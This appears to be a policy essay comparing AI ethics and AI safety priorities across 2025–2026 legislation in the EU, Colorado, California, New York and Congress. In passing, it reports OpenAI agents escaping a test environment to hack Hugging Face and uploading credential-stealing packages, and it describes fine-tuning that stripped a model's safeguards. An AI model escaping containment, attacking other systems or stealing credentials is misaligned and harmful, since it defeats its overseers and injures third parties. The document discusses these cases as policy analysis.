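For AI, the early evidence on attention and money is rougher. Swoboda and colleagues rely on indicators that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected in 2023. After the pause letter and the extinction statement, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady, and organisations working on those harms were still receiving grants. The philanthropic funding that Kamala Harris announced that November also suggested that this work had not lost support.

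These figures show that work on present harms did not collapse when talk of extinction became common, but they are much weaker evidence that it lost no attention or funding. ChatGPT made almost every subject connected with AI more prominent, so searches for bias could have risen even if talk of extinction held them back. Foundations also often plan grants months ahead, so a change in priorities in the summer of 2023 might not have affected their funding visibly by the end of the year.

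A survey of students in the same period suggests that the two concerns may even reinforce each other. Daniel Friedrich conducted it as a four-week project for an online course on AI governance. Respondents who first answered questions about AI safety later reported more support for policies against AI bias. Students who were more concerned about one subject also tended to be more concerned about the other.

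The survey had only 82 respondents. It also asked how significant the problems were and whether they deserved research funding, so one positive result could more easily have appeared by chance. The order of the questions might also have had an effect because a student who has just said that governments should prevent AI disasters may feel inconsistent opposing rules against biased AI in the next answer. Friedrich's result fits Hoes and Gilardi's first study, but it adds little to an experiment with thousands of participants.

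### Whether talk of bias distracts from catastrophe

If talk of extinction can distract people from bias, the reverse could also be true, but the catastrophic-risk camp seems to make this complaint less often. The second obstacle to collaboration that Roytburg and Miller describe concerns whether the recommendations of AI ethics are tractable, not whether they draw attention from safety.

The reverse claim, that talk of present harms draws attention from catastrophe, is hard to show. Its supporters could point to the years before ChatGPT, when discrimination dominated AI policy and the European Commission proposed an AI Act with no chapter on general-purpose models. But models were much weaker then, and few politicians would have found a catastrophe believable even if nobody had mentioned discrimination. Years of work on bias also didn't stop extinction from becoming a political issue within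 weeks in 2023.

In 2024 Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophe, which looks like better evidence for the mirror claim, that talk of present harms draws attention from catastrophe. But his stated reasons for the veto were the burden on California's AI companies, the possible harm to innovation, and the bill's neglect of smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He did not claim that the deepfake bills had used up the state's time or money. Swoboda and colleagues' demand for evidence of a cause therefore counts equally against both claims.

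The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis gives more support to the claim that present harms draw attention from catastrophic risk than to the distraction argument. In Grist's account, an immediate, visceral threat such as unemployment leaves less attention for a more distant one such as global warming. COVID-19 likewise pushed a slower danger out of the news. If the same holds for AI, a lawsuit over a teenager's death would be more likely to displace concern about a future takeover than the other way round.

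Experiments have barely tested whether attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate risks, so they could have tested whether those headlines lowered ratings of existential risks. But the regressions in their article measure the effects of the existential headlines, so the conclusion in their title applies in one direction only. Their data are public, so checking the other direction would take little work. Friedrich found that asking about bias first neither reduced concern about AI safety nor significantly increased it. With roughly 40 people in each group, though, the survey would probably have missed all but a fairly large effect.

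Evidence about public opinion fits neither claim well. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The public took so little interest in extinction that talk of it can hardly have distracted them, although it may have distracted officials. Stories of present harm seem to have increased interest in regulation, which the catastrophic-risk camp also wants.

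Trippenbach and colleagues, who belong to the AI safety community, therefore want campaigns to concentrate on everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health. They expect this to create public demand for measures against AI risks in general. A consultancy's focus groups with American conservatives and liberals give this limited support. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the message that worked with men and women of both ideologies began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and turned to future catastrophes last.

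The plan depends on whether people who start campaigning over a present harm go on to support rules for frontier AI. A parent who campaigns after a child's death might want strict testing of every powerful model, or might be satisfied with age checks on chatbots. If most people were satisfied with age checks, a campaign meant to reduce catastrophic risk would have drawn attention away from it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and ask which laws they support after they get the first one they wanted.

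Evidence is lacking on whether talk of catastrophe draws the attention of officials and funders away from present harms. Useful records would show how committee staff divided their hours before and after a surge of interest in one kind of risk, which hearings they cancelled, and which grant applications foundations rejected because their priorities had changed.

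## Which rules advanced and which were delayed in 2025 and 2026

Legislation gives some indication of how officials use their limited time, which surveys of the public can't show. At first sight, the laws of 2025 and 2026 support the present-harms camp. The EU started enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on schedule but postponed its rules for high-risk systems. California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI models, and a few months later Colorado replaced the first broad American law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one.

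This is displacement only if the frontier rules weakened the use-based rules. The use-based rules might have weakened anyway, because businesses found them expensive or politicians disliked laws against discrimination. Legislators also passed new rules on some present harms in the same two years, especially harms to children.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's main starting date was originally 2 August 2026. The Commission would gain its powers over model providers, and companies selling AI for listed uses such as hiring and credit would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission gained its powers on schedule, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed the requirements for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also moved the requirements for AI in regulated products from August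 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Accounts of this regulation give different adoption dates because they refer to different steps. The European Parliament announced its final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the text on 8 July, the date in its official title. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

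According to the regulation, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards on how companies should comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment procedures, and keeping the original date also risked significantly higher costs. The standards bodies had indeed missed two deadlines in 2025. But the regulation also cites late guidance, and the Commission was partly responsible for that because it had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

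Competitiveness was another motive. The regulation mentions enhancing "competitiveness and innovation" in explaining how to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety law. It also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to the very smallest. Raposo connects the language of simplification with Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, but considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only gained time. Raposo wanted lighter duties, but someone who wanted to keep the original ones could also object that the delay only gains time, because sixteen more months do not guarantee that the standards or authorities will be ready.

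In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on both the use-based duties for high-risk systems and the duties on general-purpose models. Of the two, the EU delayed only the high-risk duties.

One explanation is that the model rules were easier to start. They apply to relatively few companies, one central office enforces them, and developers already had a code of practice to follow. The high-risk rules apply to a much larger and more varied group of businesses and depend on authorities in 27 countries. These differences would produce the same timetable even if no EU officials cared more about catastrophic risk than about discrimination.

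The regulation also strengthened some protections against present harms by banning "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts these as two new prohibitions. The regulation describes non-consensual intimate images as sexual violence directed particularly at women and cites an urgent need for an explicit ban.

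The regulation also makes it easier to look for bias. The Act's exception for processing sensitive data such as ethnicity originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The amendments extend it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. For example, a public authority could check whether software that scores permit applications disadvantages an ethnic group, even if the software is not high-risk. The exception permits such checks but doesn't require them, so it can't replace the postponed duties.

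### What Colorado removed and what it kept

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's first law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined such discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

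This law would have required both an employer in Denver who used software to rank applicants and the software's developer to take reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. The employer would also have needed to run a risk management programme and to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial change to the software. A developer that learned its product had probably discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and its known customers.

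Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Governor Polis had signed it with reservations and, National Law Review reports, urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before its start date of February 2026. They first postponed it to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court then blocked enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge was pending. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer while its replacement was on the way.

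Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, with what CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes as broad bipartisan support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) changes the employer's and developer's duties as follows:

| Duty or right | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Employer and developer | None |
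| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Employer | None |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developer | None |
| Tell applicants about the software | Before the decision | Before the decision, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a rejection | Main reasons, the software's role, and the data used | The decision and the software's role within 30 days; details of the software and data on request |
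| Let the applicant correct personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Reconsider the decision | Opportunity to appeal | Human review where "commercially reasonable" |

The new law relies much more on rejected people to discover and challenge mistakes. This may work when software has gotten someone's qualifications wrong. It works badly for discrimination that appears only in a comparison of thousands of decisions, which a single applicant can't make. The yearly assessments would have checked for that kind of discrimination.

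Some of the remaining rights are fairly strong. A human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. The law also confirms that developers and employers can both be liable under existing discrimination law. It voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination, which addresses the British parliamentary inquiry's finding that developers pass liability to their customers.

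Enforcement looks weak. The law gives victims no new right to sue, although they keep their rights under older laws. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and usually must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. This pays for only half a year of enforcement, because the law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but it is still very little for a law that covers hiring, housing and lending.

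A pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the start of Colorado's new AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Besides retreating on hiring software, Colorado's legislators shelved three bills that would have limited police access to potentially identifying data, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, the General Assembly's summary of the 2026 session. One of the bills would have prevented government bodies from using number-plate cameras to look up people's past movements.

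### How frontier laws became weaker too

A frontier bill, California's SB 1047, also failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of the most expensive models and required them to keep the ability to shut those models down and submit to outside audits. Newsom's objections included the bill's neglect of smaller models and its failure to consider, as a use-based rule would, whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

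Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and its audits.

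New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The Illinois legislature passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, in spring 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its passage as part of an unusually active few weeks for AI safety policy.

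In both California's frontier rules and Colorado's discrimination rules, an ambitious bill with a duty of reasonable care gave way to a law based mainly on disclosure. The catastrophic-risk camp still ended the period with more than it had at the start, while supporters of Colorado's law lost most of its preventive duties before any company had to follow them. But politicians weakened the frontier rules too, which is hard to explain if those rules were simply taking political support from use-based rules.

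### Why laws on children and deepfakes do not fit a simple decline

Some use-based rules advanced quickly. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Unlike Colorado's 2026 law, SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator. New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025.

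Congress acted on sexual deepfakes even earlier. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California child-safety bill, because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Still, the child-safety laws that passed show that governments could pass new rules on present harms while working on frontier rules. The claim that talk of catastrophe displaces attention to present harms does not fit this record as a general claim, but it fits better when limited to discrimination, workplaces and police surveillance.

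The type of victim may explain part of the difference. Almost nobody defends an app that makes fake nude images of children, and banning it costs ordinary businesses nothing. A rule on hiring software applies to thousands of employers who believe they are doing nothing wrong. American political parties also disagree much more about discrimination law than about child protection. Child safety, rather than catastrophic risk, may even have drawn attention away from discrimination, since legislators who want to address present harms can now choose a more popular cause.

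### Who would lose what under federal preemption

Congress could change the balance by overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but narrower versions followed. The effect of each version depends mainly on whether it would override state laws on developing models, on using them, or both.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress. According to Biometric Update, it would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. An ordinary law against discrimination in hiring would therefore be fairly safe, but a law that imposed extra duties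 on employers only when they used AI might be overridden, because opponents could call it an undue burden.

The Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in early June, separated the two kinds of law more clearly. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the draft would override laws that specifically regulate model development but preserve laws on deployment and use, as well as product liability, civil rights law, workplace protections and consumer privacy law.

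| State rule | Probable effect of the June draft | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | National rules replace them, with enforcement by state attorneys general as well | States could not add stricter duties for three years |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Overridden; transparency duties would fall only on frontier developers | The public would learn less about the data behind smaller models |
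| California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly overridden; voluntary standards instead | People misled or harmed by deepfakes would lose a safeguard |
| Colorado's 2026 law and rules on companion chatbots | Mostly preserved, because they apply to use | Little |

The catastrophic-risk camp would gain more than it lost if the federal rules were strong. The draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed outside organisations to assess whether the developers were managing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control of AI. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, compared with its current $15 million, though Congress would still have to provide the money. If the federal office did little, state attorneys general could enforce the national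 rules, but states could not write stricter ones.

The present-harms camp would keep laws on employers, landlords and lenders but could lose the chance to regulate discrimination at its source. A state law requiring every model developer to test for racial bias before release would probably count as a law on development, so the draft would override it. The federal assessments would not replace it, because they cover only catastrophic risks. AI Now argued in 2023 that companies further down the supply chain can't repair biases in a model they did not build, and this version of preemption would leave states to regulate mainly those companies.

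Safety advocates also objected to the draft. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. The institute wanted the draft to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers. Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with the FRONTIER Act, a bill confined to advanced models. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the bill would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk.

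Reactions collected by Capitol Releases praised the bill's narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations of the new rules. If the bill overrides only state rules on catastrophic risk, people facing discrimination would lose much less protection than under the June draft, and possibly none.

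By September the Senate was discussing a stronger version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would affect rules on hiring or chatbots. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

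### Did frontier rules cause the retreat?

If frontier rules displaced use-based ones, the use-based rules should have done worse where frontier rules were advancing, and their retreat should have started after legislators turned to frontier AI. If cost, lobbying and hostility to discrimination law were responsible instead, use-based rules should have run into trouble even in places without frontier rules.

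| Place | Frontier rules at the time | Rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No American state had any when Polis first sought changes in 2024 | Legislature delayed its law, then replaced it in 2026 |
| Virginia | None | Governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's in March 2025 |
| Texas | None | Legislature dropped most of its early draft and in June 2025 banned only intentional discrimination |
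| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Governor vetoed a bill on automated management in October 2025, but state agencies adopted rules on automated decisions that year |
| Illinois | SB 315, passed in 2026 | A ban on discriminatory AI in employment took effect in January 2026 |
| European Union | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | High-risk duties postponed |

In the American cases, independent pressure explains more than displacement by frontier rules does. Colorado's law was in trouble before any state had a frontier law. Virginia rejected similar rules and Texas narrowed them, though neither passed a frontier law, while Illinois kept its employment rule as it took up frontier AI. This comparison cannot prove that frontier rules did no damage, because states willing to regulate one kind of AI problem may also be more willing to regulate another. But if displacement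 were the main cause, Virginia and Texas should have found it easier to keep strong rules on discrimination.

The stated objections also fit this explanation. Lathrop GPM, a law firm, says businesses criticised the broad risk-management and impact-assessment duties in Colorado's 2024 law. The legislature removed those duties. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, also cited the burden on business. Newsom vetoed California's SB 7 in 2025, which would have restricted how employers use software to discipline and dismiss workers. He complained that its duties were too broad and pointed to the agencies' rules on the same subject. Frontier laws apply to only a few very large developers, so most employers have no reason to lobby against them.

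Hostility to discrimination law was a separate cause at the federal level. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to reduce their use of disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended this. In December he singled out Colorado's law in an executive order against state AI laws, suggesting that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. In the same order he said that a future federal law should not override state laws on child safety. Texas's rule similarly emphasizes intent, since unequal results alone do not violate it. The dispute over whether unequal results should be illegal would have threatened Colorado's law even if nobody had worried about an AI takeover.

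Europe is harder to judge because the same institutions handled both kinds of rule. Nothing in the official reasons for the delays suggests that work on models held up the standards, which outside bodies were writing, or the national authorities, which governments had to set up. It is more plausible that this work delayed the guidelines, because the Commission's AI Office was responsible for them while it was also organising the code of practice for general-purpose models. Frontier work displaced some use-based work if managers moved lawyers from the guidelines to the code, but not if the guidelines were late because governments disagreed or because the Commission already expected a postponement.

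Staff records from the AI Office would help separate these possibilities. They should show who worked on the guidelines each month and whether those people moved when work on the code became urgent. The Commission's correspondence with companies would show whether it offered to delay the high-risk duties in return for acceptance of the model rules. Such a bargain would be strong evidence of displacement, even though businesses had asked for relief from both sets of requirements.

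In the American states, a researcher could use committee calendars, drafts, lobbying disclosures and interviews with legislators from both parties to find discrimination bills that had enough votes until a frontier bill was introduced, then compare them with similar bills in states that had no frontier bill. Governors may also have signed one bill to make it easier to veto another. Newsom vetoed SB 7 two weeks after signing SB 53, and his staff's records could show whether the first decision made the second easier. The timing alone cannot show this, because he signed the chatbot law on the same day he vetoed SB 7.

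In the most direct recent report of competition for legislative time, a present harm delayed work on catastrophic risk, rather than the reverse. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the frontier talks, cancelled a committee session planned before the August recess. Stan reports that he said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. Cruz may have had reasons other than the one he gave, and the delay could be short, since he later said the committee might still meet on the subject.

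## Which measures serve both aims and which force a choice

The two camps may want some of the same laws even when they compete for a committee's time. A measure aimed at one kind of risk is complementary if, once in force, it also reduces the other kind, independent if it leaves the other kind unchanged, and conflicting if it makes the other kind worse or harder to control. Nearly every measure also requires money and staff time, so even independent measures can compete for a budget.

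The label on a bill rarely reveals the relation. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media describe bills on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI alike as "AI legislation". The likely effects of ten common measures differ widely:

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns of harm | Gives early warning of dangerous models | Complementary if companies must report both |
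| Outside audits of developers | Find flaws that would pass into many products | Check safety tests and security | Complementary if auditors look for both |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes hidden harm to users | Exposes skipped safety tests | Complementary |
| Liability | Deters harm and compensates victims | Deters harm up to what a company can pay | Complementary, but weaker for catastrophes |
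| Duties from design to use | Reach whoever can fix a bias | Reach the developer before release | Complementary |
| Telling applicants about hiring software | Helps people challenge decisions | None | Independent |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Little | Keeps dangerous models from criminals | Independent |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Less outside scrutiny, but fewer deepfake tools | Less misuse | Partly conflicting |
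| Licensing that favours a few firms | More concentrated power | Fewer developers to supervise | Partly conflicting |
| Secrecy about dangerous capabilities | Less public accountability | Less help for attackers | Partly conflicting |

### Measures that can help with both

Incident reporting can help both camps because regulators can learn from it about problems they did not know to look for. Several reports of wrongly refused loans might reveal a biased product, and a single report of an escaped AI agent might reveal a dangerous model. But the benefit depends on what companies have to report.

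In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether the AI Act required this, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the attack caused no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded a registry of software packages with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report that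 incident.

The EU's definition therefore fits a death or a breach of fundamental rights better than a frontier model that hacks another company. California's SB 53 may miss both kinds of problem. LawAI explains that the law counts the theft of a frontier model, or loss of control over one, only if it causes death or injury. Another category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. LawAI wants developers to report events such as an autonomous cyberattack whether or not anyone gets hurt. That would help the catastrophic-risk camp, but the present-harms camp would need a separate category for harms such as discrimination.

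The EU also separates the two kinds of report. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers incidents involving high-risk systems but not model developers' duty to report to the AI Office. A national authority might learn that a ranking program rejects women while the AI Office learns of a flaw in the underlying model. Unless they share reports, neither will see the connection.

Outside audits raise a similar question of scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, with access to information such as training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm. The examples in the executive summary do not include discrimination.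 Adding discrimination to these audits would probably cost much less than auditing it separately, because negotiating secure access to a developer's data and staff is a large part of the work.

Whistleblower protection serves both camps because employees often know which tests their company skipped or which results it hid. An employee could use the same confidential channel to report a concealed security failure or evidence that a chatbot harms children. A law that protects only warnings about catastrophic risk would not cover reports of present harms.

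Liability gives companies a reason to test their products before someone gets hurt. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, add that lawsuits over present harms can expose malfunctioning systems before they cause widespread damage. But liability deters less as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million, a hundredth of that. Insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could cover one this large, so catastrophic risks also need rules that apply in advance.

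Imposing duties at every stage from design to use helps because different companies control different causes of harm. In the CV-screening example, only the developer can fix a bias in the model or stop it from helping with weapons, while the employer decides how much to rely on the results.

### The case that the choice is false

Tokson and colleagues conclude that regulators don't have to choose between present and future risks. In their longer article, Arbel and colleagues argue for regulating AI as a technology, with oversight of design, training and testing as well as use. They repeat two familiar objections to use-based rules, that general-purpose systems have no fixed use and that legislators can't list every harm in advance. They add that many risks come from the technology itself and so arise wherever people use it, and that one approval process would be more efficient than a separate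 law for every harm.

A regulator that approved systems before release could check for both discrimination and dangerous abilities in one process. Tokson and colleagues' best example is red teaming, or adversarial testing. Testers might find that a model produces abusive content and also learn how easily people can manipulate it and what dangerous information it contains.

The political part of the argument relies on a comparison with climate change. Arbel and colleagues expect a society that recognises long-term climate risks to recognise immediate ones such as extreme weather, and vice versa. This is plausible as a claim about beliefs, and it fits the experiments in which headlines about extinction did not make people less worried about bias. But a government can accept both risks and still have to choose between spending on flood defences and spending on cutting emissions.

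Arbel and colleagues accept that some worthwhile rules serve only one aim, but they deny that addressing one kind of risk impedes work on the other. Their claim is often true of the rules themselves, but it depends partly on whether the same people can do both kinds of work.

### Can an auditor of hiring software test a frontier model?

Suppose an auditor gives a hiring program 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The program selects 30% of the applicants with one kind of name and 21% of those with the other. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, so it is good evidence of bias. The audit requires statistics, realistic test cases and knowledge of employment law.

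Testing whether a frontier model will help someone make a biological weapon is a different kind of task, because the auditor is looking for the worst case rather than an average. A model that refuses 9,999 requests and complies with one has a failure rate of only 0.01%, but that one failure might be the most important result, because an attacker can keep trying until the model complies. The audit needs someone skilled at defeating safeguards to find the successful request, and a biologist to judge whether the answer would really help.

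Some habits of mind carry over between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the 163 papers in their sample that engaged seriously with the other field or combined ideas from both. About three-quarters of the papers from each field dealt with whether the evidence for safety claims was good enough. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. A safety paper warned that a tool meant to detect truthfulness inside a model might detect only whether a sentence contains a negation. An auditor who has learned to check whether a "cultural fit" score measures anything real would quickly understand that concern.

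The technical skills seem to transfer much less, since none of the papers bridging the two fields covered robustness against attack. Even public oversight, including auditing and incident reporting, appeared in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety but in only one of the 21 from AI ethics. Published research is an imperfect guide to what auditors can learn on the job, but it gives little reason to expect a bias unit could take over frontier testing.

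The two kinds of auditor could still work in the same institution. They need similar legal powers, secure ways to handle company data, and protection from the influence of the firms they inspect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations form consortia or subcontract when they lack a skill. Both kinds of auditor would also have reason to check the same safeguards. Research cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team might judge such a filter successful while a fairness team found that it blocked harmless messages from some of the people it was meant to protect.

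### Whether to limit the release of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and change the model, so publishing the weights affects almost every later attempt to control it.

The catastrophic-risk camp's best argument for limiting the publication of model weights is that it can't be undone. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people asked one of Meta's language models how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused, but after the researchers spent roughly $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues note that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. But once a company has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, or block users and repair safeguards as it could if the model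 ran only on its own servers.

The present-harms camp's best case against limiting open weights is that they allow independent scrutiny and reduce companies' power over users. With the weights, a university team can test how a model treats different dialects without asking the developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly change the model during the study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research describing open weights as "likely essential" to protect users if a company reverses its strategy. For example, a hospital that relies on a company's servers may have no alternative if the company raises its prices or withdraws the model. If only a few companies control the best models, they also decide who can afford to use them.

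Each side's case has limits. Published image generators let people make abusive deepfakes on their own computers, so open weights can increase present harms too. And restrictions in one country don't bind developers in another. Tokson and colleagues list deterring open-source AI among the ways that rules on present harms might benefit long-term safety. But people who value open models because outsiders can scrutinize them would see that as a drawback, so this part of the false-choice argument depends on agreement about a question that divides the camps.

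A narrow limit on publishing models would hinder less research than a general one. The law could restrict only models that tests have shown to give serious help with mass-casualty weapons, and most research on bias could continue with other published models. Independent researchers would need a legal right to study the restricted models under supervision, because a developer could otherwise refuse researchers whose findings might embarrass it.

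### Whether to keep dangerous capabilities secret

The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed safety report can help an attacker. If testers find a series of questions that gets past a model's safeguards, publishing it gives everyone the method. Even announcing that a model is unusually good at designing viruses might attract malicious users. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose summarised or redacted audit reports for the public, and full reports for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

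The present-harms camp can answer that companies have a strong interest in calling embarrassing information dangerous. People who use a model, or whose employer uses it, can't judge a test they aren't allowed to read about. According to LawAI, the public receives only an annual summary of incident reports under SB 53. The state cannot share the individual reports with other developers whose models might have the same fault. This also hurts the catastrophic-risk camp, because a competitor may repeat a failure it could have prevented.

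Much of the conflict disappears if the law treats a finding separately from the method that produced it. A regulator could publish which model failed, how serious the failure was and what the developer did about it, but withhold the instructions for reproducing the failure. It could also delay publication until the developer has fixed the fault. Results about discrimination rarely need such secrecy, because knowing that a model ranks women lower does not help anyone build a weapon. A secrecy rule for biological tests should therefore not cover bias tests in the same report.

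The case is harder when the developer has already released the weights and cannot repair the fault, because disclosing it would alert potential attackers as well as the public. Here the catastrophic-risk camp has the better argument, provided that someone independent of the company decides what to withhold.

### Licensing and scarce staff

Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission to develop or release the most capable models. Arbel and colleagues point out that governments already restrict who can operate a nuclear reactor. Inspectors could examine a few licensed companies closely, and less competition might give those companies more time for safety work.

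A licence may also protect those companies from competition. If applying costs $20 million, a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million can't afford to apply. A smaller number of developers would then have more power over customers and governments. This should worry both camps, since the experts in the 2025 survey rated the centralisation of power as severe. A capability threshold would keep most small firms out of the licensing system, and public funding for tests could help a new firm that crossed it. These remedies would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because a concentrated industry is usually easier to supervise.

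Scarce staff can force a choice even when the rules don't. The earlier staffing example treated everyone as interchangeable, which is most realistic for machine-learning engineers. Bias testing and frontier testing both need these engineers, and AI companies want to hire them too. Brundage and colleagues call for the number of frontier auditors to grow rapidly. Unless training programmes expand, some of those auditors will probably come from other public-interest work.

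### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

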